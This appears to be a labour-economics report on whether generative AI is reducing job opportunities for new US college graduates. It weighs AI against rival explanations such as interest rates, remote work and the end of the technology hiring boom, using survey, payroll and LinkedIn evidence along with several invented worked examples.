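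Underemployment and unemployment are more informative together. In early 2026, about 5.6% of recent graduates in the labour force were unemployed and 41.5% of those in work were underemployed, so the share with a graduate job was:

0.944 × 0.585 = 55.2%

In the third quarter, unemployment fell to 5.2%, but by the same calculation the share of graduates in graduate jobs also fell, by 0.7 points to 54.5%. That 0.7-point fall is small enough to be noise, but the drop in unemployment did not come with a larger share of graduates in graduate jobs.

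The underemployment rate can also improve because underemployed graduates lose their jobs. If 34 of 80 employed graduates are underemployed, the rate is 42.5%. If five of those 34 then lose their jobs, it falls to 29 out of 75, or 38.7%.

A widely quoted alternative estimate from the Strada Education Foundation and the Burning Glass Institute puts underemployment at 52% for new graduates and 45% ten years later. Wildavsky (2026), in *The Misplaced Panic Over "Underemployed" College Graduates*, objects that it excludes graduates who went on to earn a higher degree, about 38% of the total. If none of them were underemployed, the ten-year rate for all graduates would be 28% (0.62 × 45%). The exclusion also matters for early warning, because a hiring freeze that sent more of the strongest graduates to law school would raise Strada's rate without anyone taking a worse job.

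Differences between subjects are large and mostly unrelated to AI. Lichtenberg reports that criminal justice (65.8%), performing arts (63.9%) and fine arts (58.9%) had the highest underemployment rates in 2024. Computer engineering and computer science instead had two of the four highest unemployment rates, at 7.8% and 7.0%. One possible reason is that computing graduates wait for a job in their field, as the Economic Innovation Group suggests graduates in AI-exposed subjects may do. If so, a hiring freeze in computing would raise underemployment only once graduates gave up waiting and took other work.

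### Scoring a degree by the jobs it used to lead to

The underemployment rate treats all graduate jobs alike, so a computer science graduate who becomes a schoolteacher does not count as underemployed. Ranking majors by AI exposure avoids this problem and also includes graduates who have never worked.

Orr, Tucker and Warren (2026), in *Graduating Into Disruption*, calculate a major's exposure from the jobs its earlier graduates took soon after finishing, as recorded in the ACS. They then average the AI exposure scores of those jobs. In this invented example, each column shows where a major's graduates went before generative AI:

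| Exposure score of the job | Business major | Nursing major |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 60% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 30% | 10% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 90% |
| 0.1 | 10% | 0% |
| **Exposure of the major** | **0.64** | **0.32** |

The business major's score is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.64. It is essential to calculate this from earlier graduates' jobs, because displacement would distort a score based on current jobs. If employers stopped hiring a third of the business graduates who would have taken the most exposed jobs, and those people went to work in cafés scored at 0.1, the score based on current jobs would drop to 0.50. The major would look less exposed to AI because its graduates had lost access to exposed work.

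A major's average exposure score doesn't show how easily its graduates could move into less exposed work. A major that sends all its graduates into jobs scored 0.5 has the same average as one that sends half into jobs scored 0.9 and half into jobs scored 0.1, but only the second has an established route into work that AI barely affects. Orr and colleagues therefore set out to compare majors that lead to a narrow set of exposed jobs with majors that offer less exposed alternatives.

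The September version of *Graduating into Disruption* uses the Census Bureau's Post-Secondary Employment Outcomes data, which link graduates of participating universities to job records. It reports that among new graduates of the most AI-exposed majors, initial employment fell by 5 percentage points and earnings by 13%. Part of the fall in earnings came from graduates moving into lower-paying sectors. Gioino (2026), in *College grads shut out of AI-exposed majors*, reports that they are ending up in retail and food service.

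These large falls are the strongest evidence so far that graduates are moving into other occupations, not just taking longer to enter their intended ones. Palmer (2026), in *AI Created Recession-Like Job Market for Some New Grads*, compares entering the job market with a degree in computer science or a related major to graduating into a major recession. At the Dallas Fed, Smith (2026), in *AI plays a role in weak labor market for college graduates*, concludes that AI has probably reduced demand for jobs whose tasks it does more efficiently than people. Hill (2026), in *A Clearer Picture of AI and the College Job Market*, agrees that the evidence by major strengthens the case that AI is responsible, but thinks the technology industry's pullback after its earlier hiring boom is still part of the explanation.

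The records show each employer's industry but not the worker's occupation, so an accountant at a supermarket's head office counts as a retail worker. Someone with no job in the records may be studying for a master's degree, so the 5-point fall in employment is not all unemployment.

The results are consistent with Fairlie and Wu's finding that unemployment did not jump for the class of 2026. Fairlie and Wu pooled all majors, and graduates working in shops count as employed. If the most exposed majors produced a fifth of graduates, a 5-point fall in their employment rate would lower the whole class's rate by only one point.

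### Why the pay figures disagree

A 13% fall in earnings is compatible with the ADP payroll records, in which pay has barely changed, because the two sources measure different things. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used the ADP records to track the base salaries of full-time workers within groups of similarly exposed jobs. If an audit firm hires eight graduates instead of ten at the same pay, salaries in accounting don't change. The two who go to work in shops earn much less, but their pay is counted with that of other shop workers, where it looks normal. Only data that track graduates by field of study will show the loss.

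Graduates moving to lower-paid sectors are unlikely to explain the whole fall in pay. If graduate jobs pay $60,000, shop or restaurant jobs pay $30,000, and 80% of a major's employed graduates normally have graduate jobs, their average pay is $54,000. For switching alone to cut that average by 13%, the share in graduate jobs would have to drop from 80% to about 57%. A shift that large should be obvious in any survey of graduates' occupations. Lower pay or shorter hours within the same sector probably account for much of the rest.

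### Most computing graduates still worked in computing in 2024

The Economic Innovation Group found no shift in graduates' occupations in the American Community Survey. For each degree, its researchers identified the three most common broad occupations among young graduates in 2015–2019, then tracked the share of later graduates working in them. That share changed little up to 2024 for computer science, for the degrees most exposed to AI as a group, and for all degrees combined. The share of computer science graduates working in computer and mathematical jobs fell by less than a percentage point between the pre-pandemic average and 2023–2024.

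This is good evidence against a mass exit from computing by 2024, but the test is coarse. The three usual occupations for computer science graduates include office and administrative support, so an aspiring programmer who became an office clerk still counts as working in a usual occupation. A move from software development to a helpdesk may not register either, because both are computer jobs. The sample also covers graduates aged 22 to 27, many of whom already had jobs when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and a hiring freeze leaves them in those jobs.

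The Economic Innovation Group also cites a study by Morgan Frank and colleagues, which used LinkedIn profiles and course syllabuses. It found that after ChatGPT's release, students whose courses were more exposed to AI found jobs faster and earned more, which is nearly the opposite of the Census result. The data sources may explain part of the difference, since people have little reason to add a café job to LinkedIn, while employers' wage records include it. The LinkedIn study also measures exposure by what students were taught, and a course that covers tasks AI can perform may also teach students how to use AI.

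### Measuring a change in the mix of jobs

The dissimilarity index summarises how far a group's mix of occupations has changed between two dates. It is half the sum of the absolute changes in each occupation's share of employment:

D = ½ × Σ |new share − old share|

| Occupation | Old share | New share | Absolute change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analysts | 50% | 40% | 10 |
| Nurses | 30% | 32% | 2 |
| Shop workers | 20% | 28% | 8 |
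| **Sum** | | | **20** |

If the absolute changes in occupations' shares of workers add up to 20 percentage points, 10% of workers would have to change occupation to restore the old mix. Halving the total avoids counting each move twice, since someone who moves from analysis to retail changes two shares. The Economic Innovation Group's version for computing graduates, called the L1 distance, does not halve the total and would give 20.

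The same index can compare two groups at one date. Across the seven broad occupational groups in the Economic Policy Institute's 2026 figures, the index is about 12% between graduates aged 22 to 27 and graduates of all ages, mainly because young graduates are less likely to be managers. It is about 46% between young graduates and people of the same age without a four-year degree.

The index doesn't show whether a shift is for better or worse. D would be the same if 10 points of employment had moved from shops into analysis, which most people would call progress. It also leaves out people without jobs. Because D is never negative, random error in a survey pushes it up. With random samples of 1,000 workers at each date and the old shares above, D would average about 2.4% even if nothing had changed.

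### AI compared with earlier technologies

The Budget Lab at Yale University uses this index to test whether the mix of US jobs is changing faster than it did when earlier technologies arrived. It compares the change since ChatGPT's release with the change over the same number of months after the introduction of computers and other technologies. By autumn 2025, it had 33 months of data. The lab's *Evaluating the Impact of AI on the Labor Market* (2025) found that the mix was changing somewhat faster than in the past, but that the difference was not large and had begun before AI was in wide use.

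The lab reached much the same conclusion in its update of 14 October 2026. EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that shifts in the occupational mix still did not clearly track AI's arrival, and that the lab found no connection between AI use and employment or unemployment.

The lab's evidence on young people is slightly less reassuring. In the 2025 study, the mix of jobs had shifted a little more among 20- to 24-year-olds than among older workers, according to Workplace Insight's *Yale study finds little evidence that AI is taking people’s jobs*. The researchers cautioned that a weak labour market could have caused this. They also compared the occupations of young and older graduates, which should be growing less alike if AI were closing entry-level jobs to new graduates while leaving established workers in place. According to the Economic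 Policy Institute's summary of this work, no such divergence had appeared.

The national mix of occupations can be stable despite the large gap in payroll records. In the ADP sample, the share of 22- to 25-year-olds' jobs in the two most exposed quintiles fell from about 57% in November 2022 to about 52% in June 2026. If occupations are split only into exposed and less exposed, the index for this age group is therefore about 5%. The group holds around 7% of all jobs in the sample, so its shift would move the index for all workers by only about 0.4 points. That change is too small to distinguish from ordinary movement between occupations.

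### Diverted before they start

If graduates were leaving exposed occupations for safer ones, payroll records should show more workers switching between exposure groups. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no meaningful change in this switching, but their measure only covers people who already had a job in the sample. An accounting graduate whose first job is in a shop doesn't count as switching, so a hiring freeze could divert thousands of such graduates without raising the measured rate.

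Among 22- to 25-year-olds, growth in jobs less exposed to AI has offset only about two-thirds of the fall in more exposed ones, and the totals don't show who filled the new jobs. Young people without degrees may have taken them, while would-be analysts went back to university or found work at employers outside the sample.

### Harm or healthy adjustment?

Graduates have always taken jobs outside their field, and moving out of shrinking occupations is how a labour market is supposed to adapt. A computing graduate who becomes a maths teacher may be better off than one who spends a year applying for programming jobs. The New York Fed cautions that underemployed graduates aren't necessarily in low-paid or unskilled work, and some use these jobs to gain experience before moving on. Others may get stuck in them, which is one way a bad start can lead to lasting losses.

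Pay is the best way to tell harmful changes in occupation from harmless ones. Graduates who end up outside their field may have had weaker grades or different ambitions, so comparing them with classmates who got the usual jobs would exaggerate the damage. It is better to compare everyone who took a given major with earlier classes in that major at the same point after graduation, adjusting for general changes in pay. The comparison should include people with no earnings and ideally record hours, since wage records often don't show whether someone has a low hourly rate or works part-time.

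The Census results point to harm, because earnings would not have fallen by 13% while fewer people were in work if graduates had been moving to equally good jobs elsewhere. Graduates of exposed majors may still earn more than others, since the Economic Innovation Group finds that the most exposed degrees have the highest wages. But a smaller advantage is still a loss for someone who chose a degree, and perhaps borrowed for it, based on what earlier graduates earned.

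First-year pay can't show whether the loss will last. A graduate who starts 13% behind would catch up in about five years by getting raises of 6% a year while others get 3%, but would never catch up if everyone got the same percentage raises. For 2023 graduates, the first class to enter work after ChatGPT's release, that comparison will not be complete until 2028.

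## Could something other than AI explain these signals?

Almost every estimate so far compares jobs that are more exposed to AI with jobs that are less exposed, but the two groups also differ in many other ways. Exposed jobs are mostly office jobs, and many are in technology, finance and professional services, require a degree, or can be done from home. Anything that hurt this kind of work after 2021 would look like an effect of AI in the data. Possible alternative explanations are that the Federal Reserve raised interest rates more sharply than it had in forty years, technology firms ended a pandemic hiring boom, many office staff kept working from home, and hiring slowed across the economy.

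Economists test a rival explanation by adding a measure of it to the regression as a control. This in effect compares exposed and unexposed occupations that are equally sensitive to interest rates, for example, or equally easy to do from home. Brynjolfsson and colleagues did this with the ADP payroll records. The table shows, in percentage points, how much more slowly employment of 22- to 25-year-olds grew in the most exposed fifth of occupations than in the least exposed fifth between November 2022 and June 2026, with standard errors in brackets.

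| Control added | Firms present since 2018 | Firms present since 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| None | −17.9 (3.6) | −19.3 (3.3) |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 (4.1) | −17.4 (3.8) |
| Share of advertisements offering remote work | −15.2 (4.6) | −18.5 (4.7) |
| Whether the job can be done from home | −17.3 (4.0) | −17.1 (3.7) |
| Share of workers with a degree | −9.1 (5.3) | −5.9 (7.5) |
| Interest rates, remote advertisements and degrees together | −8.0 (5.7) | −5.1 (7.5) |

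Of the controls, only education changes the estimate much. But a control removes only the part of a factor's effect that its measure captures. If interest-rate sensitivity is measured poorly, controlling for it will hardly change the estimate, even if interest rates caused the whole fall.

### Interest rates

When borrowing costs rise, firms postpone expansion and need fewer recruits. In *Looking for the Ladder*, Iscenko and Curto Millet (2026) argue that higher borrowing costs explain the fall in young workers' employment better than AI does. Both work for Google, which sells AI products. The Fed began raising rates in March 2022, just as advertisements for occupations exposed to AI peaked. About 38% of workers in the most exposed fifth of occupations are in information, finance or professional and technical services, compared with less than 2% in the least exposed fifth. The two researchers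 regard these industries as among the most sensitive to the cost of capital. Advertisements for exposed jobs also fell further than others in early 2020, when generative AI could not have been responsible.

They add that employers could not have replaced junior staff with AI so quickly. Nearly half of the fall in employment among young software engineers and customer service workers had happened by June 2023. OpenAI did not let companies build ChatGPT into their own software until March 2023, and it launched a business version with data protection that August. At the end of 2023, fewer than 10% of large US businesses planned to use AI to produce goods or services within six months.

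However, an employer can stop recruiting because it expects AI to do the work later. Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues (2026) raise this possibility in *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT*, but they cite an experiment in which evidence of AI's abilities changed employers' beliefs without changing their hiring plans.

Frank and colleagues also provide the most direct evidence that interest rates matter. They used unemployment insurance records to estimate the monthly probability that a worker in each of 22 broad occupation groups was claiming benefits. Workers in exposed groups, such as computing, are usually much less likely to claim than workers in unexposed groups, such as construction. That gap narrowed sharply from early 2022 and disappeared in some quarters between 2023 and 2025. In a model that dated the change to ChatGPT's release, the estimated effect of AI exposure was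 large. Once the model allowed exposed groups to respond differently to the Fed's policy rate, the AI effect was no longer statistically significant and added almost nothing to the model's explanatory power.

That result has two limits. Interest rates were high for most of the period after ChatGPT's release, so the model can't easily separate their effect from AI's. Benefit claims also miss first-time jobseekers.

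Brynjolfsson and colleagues respond by controlling for each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates, which changes their estimate only from −17.9 to −17.8 points, as the table shows. They measure sensitivity using earlier research on how employment in each occupation responded to past rate changes. By this measure, AI-exposed jobs are less sensitive than average, because construction and similar work is the most sensitive. The researchers acknowledge that the measure is based on changes before 2020 and mostly reflects goods-producing industries, so it may not capture how the 2022 rate increases affected office work. It also covers workers of all ages, and young workers may be more sensitive.

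Tucker's *You're (not) Hired* tests interest rates differently, by estimating how industries' employment and hiring respond to unexpected changes in monetary policy. Industries with high AI exposure were not particularly sensitive to these shocks. Shocks up to 2023 could still account for as much as a quarter of the relative decline in young workers' employment by mid-2025, which would be 3 points of the 12% fall in the most exposed industries. They could not explain why hires fell so fast. Meng and Chen tried a similar test on the same government records, but their measure of interest-rate sensitivity was too weak to show whether interest rates explained the decline.

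The best evidence that interest rates are not the whole explanation is that the payroll gap kept widening after rates levelled off and then fell. The early part of the decline is harder to attribute to AI. After allowing for changes in each firm's total employment, *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) found a significant fall for exposed young workers only from 2024, and concluded that other factors had caused at least part of the earlier decline.

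Two other sources place a change after 2022. Wang and colleagues found that employers began shifting their advertisements away from AI-exposed work only after the third quarter of 2023, when business versions of the tools were arriving. In Anthropic's analysis, young people's entry into exposed jobs diverged from their entry into other jobs in 2024. Interest rates may therefore have started the slump and AI prolonged it. But the within-firm estimates have weakened since Brynjolfsson and colleagues wrote their note, so this account has less support than it did in February 2026.

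### The end of the technology boom

Job advertisements for software developers peaked in early 2022 and then fell sharply. Frank and colleagues consider this more consistent with the end of a hiring bubble than with automation, and they suggest that a tax change also contributed. From the 2022 tax year, US companies had to spread the deduction for domestic research costs, including developers' salaries, over five years instead of taking it at once. This raised the immediate cost of employing developers, though Frank and colleagues know of no peer-reviewed estimate of its effect on jobs.

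Both explanations could account for much of the decline among young programmers, but neither accounts for the rest of the payroll gap. Excluding computer occupations hardly changes the gap, and excluding technology firms shrinks it only a little. The gap also includes young customer service representatives, whose salaries were not research costs.

### Remote work

Remote work may make it harder for managers to train and mentor new staff, which would lead companies with remote teams to prefer experienced recruits. Remote work explains 64% of the recent rise in unemployment among young college graduates, according to *Remote Work Leaves Younger Workers Sidelined* (Liberty Street Economics, 2026). Natalia Emanuel of the New York Fed and her co-authors Harrington and Pallais also argue that the timing points to remote work rather than generative AI as the main cause.

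A study reported by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) compares occupations that can be done remotely, such as software development, with in-person ones, such as nursing. Between 2017–2019 and 2022–2024, unemployment among graduates aged 28 or younger in remote-capable jobs rose by about one percentage point, while it fell slightly among older workers in the same fields. In in-person jobs, unemployment rates differed little between younger and older graduates. People without degrees showed a similar pattern.

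The difficulty is that remote-capable jobs are largely the same jobs that AI can do. Suppose that remote work cuts junior hiring by 10% and AI has no effect at all, in these 100 invented occupations:

| | Can be done from home | Must be done in person |
|---|---|---|
| More exposed to AI | 40 occupations, hiring −10% | 10 occupations, no change |
| Less exposed to AI | 10 occupations, hiring −10% | 40 occupations, no change |

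Average hiring falls 8% in the more exposed occupations and 2% in the less exposed ones. An analyst who looked only at AI exposure could attribute this gap of 6 percentage points to AI, when all of it is due to remote work. If AI were the cause, an analyst who looked only at remote work could make the opposite error. Comparing occupations within each column gives the correct gap of zero, but this depends on the 20 occupations where remote work and AI exposure don't go together.

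Lambert and Schindler (2026), in *The Broken Ladder*, compared the effects of remote work and AI exposure using data on 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements from the US, the UK, Canada and Australia between 2017 and 2025. When they estimated both effects together, remote work still predicted a fall in early-career hiring, while the effect of AI exposure shrank sharply and was often indistinguishable from zero. The remote work result also held with other exposure measures, and when they used actual adoption of remote work instead of a job's suitability for it.

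Remote work explains only a small part of the gap in the ADP payroll data. Controlling for Lambert and Schindler's own measure of it reduces the gap from −17.9 to −15.2 points. Brynjolfsson and colleagues then followed Lambert and Schindler's method as closely as they could and still found that AI exposure predicted a fall in the junior share of new hires. They attribute the difference in results to the data. Lambert and Schindler use online professional profiles and job advertisements, and define junior hires by the seniority of the role. Brynjolfsson and colleagues use payroll records and define them by age, so a 24-year-old with a more senior job title counts as junior only in their analysis.

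Jobs that are highly exposed to AI but done in person, such as bank teller, receptionist, office clerk and bookkeeper, are the most useful for separating the effect of AI from that of remote work. Among occupations that people can't do remotely, young workers' employment still grew more slowly in the more exposed ones, which remote work cannot explain. The test is limited because few in-person occupations are in the most exposed fifth and only two remote-capable ones are in the least exposed fifth. Tellers and clerks were also losing work to online services long before ChatGPT.

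Remote work and AI may also reinforce each other. The economist David Deming argues in Forked Lightning's *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI* that the pandemic split junior jobs into separate tasks and made routine office work machine-readable. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite research suggesting that firms that adopted remote work were later more likely to adopt generative AI. If Deming is right, the fall can't be cleanly divided between the two, because AI's effect depends on remote work having come first.

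### A general hiring slump

A hiring slowdown hurts young people most, whatever its cause. US employers hired about 4.4 people a month for every 100 employees in spring 2022 and about 3.3 in early 2026, according to data compiled by the Economic Policy Institute. That returned the hires rate to its 2013–2014 level, during the recovery from the Great Recession. Fewer people left their jobs too, mainly because fewer quit. The institute finds that hiring fell less than average in the industries that employ many young graduates, and most in leisure and hospitality, where AI exposure is low. It concludes that the cause is a sluggish labour market, not AI.

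Industry figures are a crude test of that claim. Between 2023 and 2026, employment grew 11.0% in private education and health services and fell 1.8% in professional and business services, the two sectors that employ the most young graduates. Combining them hides the weakness in professional and business services, where exposed jobs are common. Industry figures also would not show an accounting firm hiring fewer trainees and more experienced accountants.

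St. Louis Fed's *It’s (Still) the Business Cycle* (2026), by Rodgers and Kassens, describes the same "low-hire, low-fire" market, in which firms keep the staff they have and stop adding more. In a follow-up for the St. Louis Fed, Rodgers and Kassens estimated how much five factors contributed to the change in recent graduates' outcomes between April 2023 and December 2025, in percentage points:

| | Employment rate | Unemployment rate |
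|---|---|---|
| Fewer job openings | −2.64 | +2.20 |
| More advertisements requiring AI skills | −0.79 | +1.68 |
| Contraction in manufacturing | +2.22 | −1.60 |
| Changes in the foreign-born population and women's federal employment | +0.15 | −0.10 |
| **Total predicted by the model** | **−1.06** | **+2.18** |
| **Actual change** | **−3.23** | **+1.98** |

Job openings are the largest factor, which supports the general-slump explanation. However, AI's estimated contribution to unemployment is about three-quarters as large, and the model doesn't fully separate AI's effect from other causes. An employer that no longer needs a junior analyst because of AI posts one fewer job opening, so the first row could include some of AI's effect. The second row measures demand for skills such as machine learning, not work that AI has taken over. The model also explains only a third of the fall in the employment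 rate, and it implies that shrinking manufacturing raised graduates' employment by more than two points, which is hard to believe.

Young people who were never likely to get AI-exposed jobs are also struggling, which is further evidence of a general slump. The Economic Innovation Group finds that employment rates have lagged among young US adults at every level of education. In Canada, weak hiring accounted for more than 89% of the recent rise in youth unemployment, according to the research organisation CSLS (2026), and teenagers' employment rate has fallen to its lowest in five decades, excluding the pandemic. Few teenagers work as financial analysts or programmers, so AI is unlikely to explain their difficulties.

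A slump that hit all young workers alike would not open a gap between exposed and other jobs, so a slump could explain the gap in the ADP records only if exposed jobs were unusually sensitive to the business cycle. Meng and Chen checked this with the monthly household survey. Their triple difference for July 2025 to September 2026 was −0.127, and it shrank to −0.092 when they left out the most cyclically sensitive fifth of occupations. The smaller estimate has a standard error of 0.064, so it is consistent with a true gap of zero.

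### Education as a cause, and as a channel for AI

Controlling for the share of workers with a degree cuts the payroll estimate by half or more. The pandemic could be one reason. Students whose schooling or university studies it disrupted may have learned less, so employers who rely on graduates would find fewer applicants worth hiring. The effect would be greatest in occupations that need a degree, which are also the most exposed to AI.

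Brynjolfsson and colleagues offer another interpretation, that an occupation's share of graduates may partly measure how much of its work AI can do, because generative AI is best at textbook knowledge. Controlling for that share would then remove some of AI's own effect, just as holding soil moisture constant would hide some of rain's effect on harvests. They therefore treat the two estimates as a range. The better figure is −18 points if the share of graduates mainly reflects AI exposure, or −9 if it mainly reflects separate problems in the market for graduates.

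The data don't let us distinguish with much confidence between an effect of AI and a general decline in the market for new graduates. No occupation in the least exposed fifth has more than 35% graduates, so there are no highly educated jobs with little AI exposure to compare with the exposed ones. This is why the standard errors grow so much when the analysis controls for education. Frank and colleagues think the weaker estimate with this control is what we would expect if the whole market for new graduates had deteriorated, with AI playing no special part.

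When Meng and Chen restricted the household survey to people with degrees, the triple difference was −0.122, almost the same as in the full sample. That suggests the gap doesn't simply reflect differences between graduates and non-graduates. But the standard error was 0.083, so a sample this small could easily produce the result by chance.

### Trends that began before ChatGPT

If AI caused the decline, graduates' entry into exposed jobs should have weakened after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Frank and colleagues tested this with 10.6 million LinkedIn profiles. The classes of 2013 to 2020 followed nearly identical paths, taking more than their share of the most exposed jobs in the first few months after graduation. The classes of 2021 and 2022 took fewer, and their shortfall began months before the release. They were also under-represented in well-paid jobs, which suggests a broader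 decline in opportunities for graduates.

Frank and colleagues also show that a recent cohort can misleadingly appear to be in trouble. In their full sample, 2023 and 2024 graduates who found exposed jobs had taken longer to do so than their classmates, whereas in earlier years such graduates had been faster. But the data end in December 2024, so the researchers had followed the newest graduates for less time than earlier classes. When they counted only jobs started within a year of graduation, 2023 graduates entering exposed work still found jobs faster than their classmates.

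This is good evidence that AI did not start the decline, but weaker evidence that AI has not contributed since. Language models improved gradually, without a jump at ChatGPT's launch, so their effect on hiring would probably have grown gradually too. The LinkedIn data include only people who found a job, and no jobs started after 2024.

The payroll records, which run to mid-2026, also show an earlier trend. By mid-2020, when lockdowns hit in-person jobs hardest, employment of young workers in the most exposed fifth of occupations had risen about 13 percentage points relative to the least exposed fifth, compared with 2018–2019. That gap has since fallen about 30 points. Brynjolfsson and colleagues count 13 of those points as a reversal of the pandemic boom and the other 17 as a decline below the 2018–2019 level. The gap had returned to that level by November 2022, so if the fall had only been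 a correction, it should have stopped then.

The speed of the fall supports the AI explanation less. The first 13 points took about 29 months, or 0.45 points a month, and the next 17 took 43 months, or 0.40 points a month. The decline therefore continued at much the same pace after ChatGPT's release and did not accelerate as AI improved. The two periods may have had different causes, since part of the earlier fall came from restaurants and shops rehiring after lockdown. But a single cause that began in 2020 and has persisted, such as remote work, would also fit this steady decline.

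### The same pattern in earlier recessions

Meng and Chen calculated the same triple difference for the 2001 and 2008–2009 recessions and their aftermath, long before generative AI existed. The data source, age groups, industry ranking and 21 states are the same as in their analysis of the recent fall. Each figure below is a change in the logarithm of employment:

| | 2001 | 2008–2009 | Recent, to the end of 2025 |
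|---|---|---|---|
| Young, exposed industries | −0.108 | −0.259 | −0.143 |
| Young, other industries | +0.062 | −0.090 | +0.082 |
| Older, exposed industries | −0.068 | −0.077 | +0.023 |
| Older, other industries | −0.065 | −0.101 | +0.069 |
| **Triple difference** | **−0.168** | **−0.193** | **−0.178** |

The triple differences are equivalent to relative falls of about 15%, 18% and 16%. Young people in office-based industries lost ground to a similar extent when the dot-com boom collapsed and again in the financial crisis, so a gap of this size does not show that AI is the cause.

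In both recessions, exposed industries also cut their older workers. But in the recent period, older workers' employment in these industries rose slightly, although the estimate (+0.023, standard error 0.017) is imprecise and could reflect no change. The recent gap also appeared without a recession. Meng and Chen calculated the triple difference for 30 periods between 2004 and 2019, excluding the 2007–2009 recession, and 95% of the results fell between −0.084 and +0.083. The recent figure is well outside that range, so something unusual happened to young workers in these industries, but the size of the gap can't identify the cause.

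Meng and Chen then tested whether the gap is related to AI exposure. They randomly reassigned the exposure labels among industries 999 times and recalculated the triple difference each time. A gap as large as the real one almost never appeared (p = 0.002). When they swapped labels only within the same broad sector, so that a software publisher's label could go to a broadcaster but not a builder, a gap that large appeared about one time in eight (p = 0.121). So when they compare similar industries, they can't be confident that the more exposed ones lost more young workers. Interest rates, remote work and the end of the technology boom also affected some sectors much more than others, which makes them hard to rule out. However, Tucker found the link between AI exposure and fewer young workers in most sectors.

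### Firms that adopt AI, at home and abroad

Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger took a more direct approach, comparing US firms that use AI with firms that don't. They counted a firm as an adopter if it had advertised jobs dedicated to generative AI. Frank and colleagues report that junior employment at adopters began to fall relative to other firms in 2023, but that in the study's overall figures, junior employment had already levelled off relative to senior employment in mid-2022.

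Danish research is evidence against AI as the cause. Humlum and Vestergaard linked AI use to detailed records of workers and their workplaces. Their first study, as Iscenko and Curto Millet summarise it, ruled out even small effects on earnings and hours, and found no change in job creation or destruction at workplaces that adopted AI. Employment of early-career workers fell, as in the US, but AI adoption did not explain the decline. By the second round of research, nearly everyone in workplaces that supported chatbots was using them, but Frank and colleagues report that there was still no measurable effect on earnings. The wage differences between users and non-users existed before ChatGPT.

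Several studies from elsewhere show the same pattern but don't settle its cause. Bagnoli, Bouquet and colleagues (2026) found that early-career employment shrank after 2022 in both the US and the European Union, and shrank more in groups with high AI exposure. Central banks in both places raised interest rates that year, so we would expect the two to look similar whether AI or higher rates caused the decline. Meng and Chen cite French evidence that employers hired fewer young people on permanent contracts in highly exposed jobs and also ended fewer of those contracts, a low-hire, low-fire pattern.

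They also cite a Swedish study that gives reason for caution about the age pattern. Swedish employment law favours longer-serving staff when employers cut jobs, so a firm that needs fewer people for any reason will tend to end up with fewer young workers. Something similar may happen in the US, where Meng and Chen found a larger relative fall among young workers in the more unionised parts of the economy (−0.227) than in the less unionised parts (−0.163). They chose that test after seeing their main results, and it doesn't show that unions caused the difference.

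Other US research finds that adopting AI can go with more junior hiring. Meng and Chen cite a study in which firms that took up GitHub Copilot, an AI programming assistant, hired more entry-level software engineers. Growing firms may simply be quicker to buy new tools, which illustrates the main weakness of all these comparisons. Firms choose whether to adopt AI, and adopters differ from other firms in ways that also affect hiring. Brynjolfsson and colleagues list this among several problems:

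- **Choice.** A technology firm that overhired in 2021 may be both cutting its graduate intake and advertising for AI specialists. The fall in junior jobs would have happened without AI.
- **Measurement.** Staff at a supposed non-adopter may use ChatGPT on their own accounts. If both groups of firms use AI, comparing them will understate its effect.
- **Anticipation.** A firm that stops recruiting in 2023 because it expects to install AI in 2025 appears to have cut jobs before adopting, so the fall looks like an earlier trend.
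- **Spillovers.** If adopters hire 80 graduates instead of 100 and other firms take on the remaining 20, adopters end up hiring a third fewer than the others (80 against 120), although total hiring has not changed. If adopters instead win customers from their rivals, the rivals may cut jobs too, and the comparison will miss part of the harm.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues can't compare AI adopters with non-adopters in the ADP records because the firms are anonymous, so they grouped states by how heavily people there use Claude. Employment of young workers in the most exposed jobs fell about 19% in the states with the highest use and fell least where use was lowest. By region, it fell about 21% in the West, 13% in the Northeast, 9% in the Midwest and 7% in the South. AI would produce this pattern, but so might the technology slump or remote work, since the technology industry and remote office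 jobs are concentrated in many of the same places.

### What would separate AI from each rival

These explanations can all be partly true, so the useful tests are ones where AI and a rival predict different things:

| Rival explanation | Expected if the rival is the main cause | Expected if AI is the main cause | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interest rates | The gap narrows after rates fall | The gap keeps widening after rates fall | Widened to mid-2026, though rates may act with a delay |
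| End of the technology boom | The gap is confined to software and technology firms | Other exposed jobs, such as customer service, also lose young workers | Other exposed jobs are affected |
| Remote work | Junior hiring recovers where staff return to the office, whatever the AI exposure | Exposed jobs done in person lose young workers too | Studies disagree |
| General hiring slump | The gap closes once overall hiring recovers | The gap survives the recovery | Hiring has not recovered, so the test is not yet possible |
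| Weaker education | The same cohorts do badly in every kind of graduate job, and later cohorts recover | Only exposed work suffers, and later cohorts do no better | Too early to tell |
| Trend from before ChatGPT | The gap grows at a steady pace | The gap grows faster as AI improves and spreads | Roughly steady since mid-2020 |

In the payroll records, young workers lost ground where people hand whole tasks to AI and held steady where people use it as an assistant. None of the rival explanations obviously predicts this pattern. Meng and Chen found a difference in the same direction in the household survey, but it was too imprecise to confirm the pattern and depended on how they treated earlier trends.

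Records that link each worker to an employer and show when that employer began using AI would allow better tests. Meng and Chen want measures of AI use that predate the hiring decision, and data on vacancies, whether firms replaced people who left, and why jobs ended. With those, a researcher could compare two similar firms that face the same interest rates and have the same remote-work policy, and see whether the one that adopted AI stopped replacing junior staff who left.

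## How large must a change be before the data can confirm it?

Before researchers can say whether AI caused a fall in graduate hiring, they have to show that hiring fell by more than chance would explain. Most of the available sources can confirm only large changes. In the monthly Current Population Survey (CPS), young workers' employment in exposed jobs would have to fall by about 11% relative to everyone else's before researchers would usually detect the change, even if they pooled more than two years of interviews.

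### Sampling error and the minimum detectable effect

A survey uses some people's answers to estimate a figure for everyone, so a different sample drawn the same way would give a slightly different result. The standard error measures the typical size of these chance differences. If 5% of graduates in the labour force are unemployed and a survey reaches 400 of them, the standard error is:

√(0.05 × 0.95 ÷ 400) = 1.09 percentage points

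A comparison of two such surveys contains the errors of both, so the standard error of the change is about 1.54 points.

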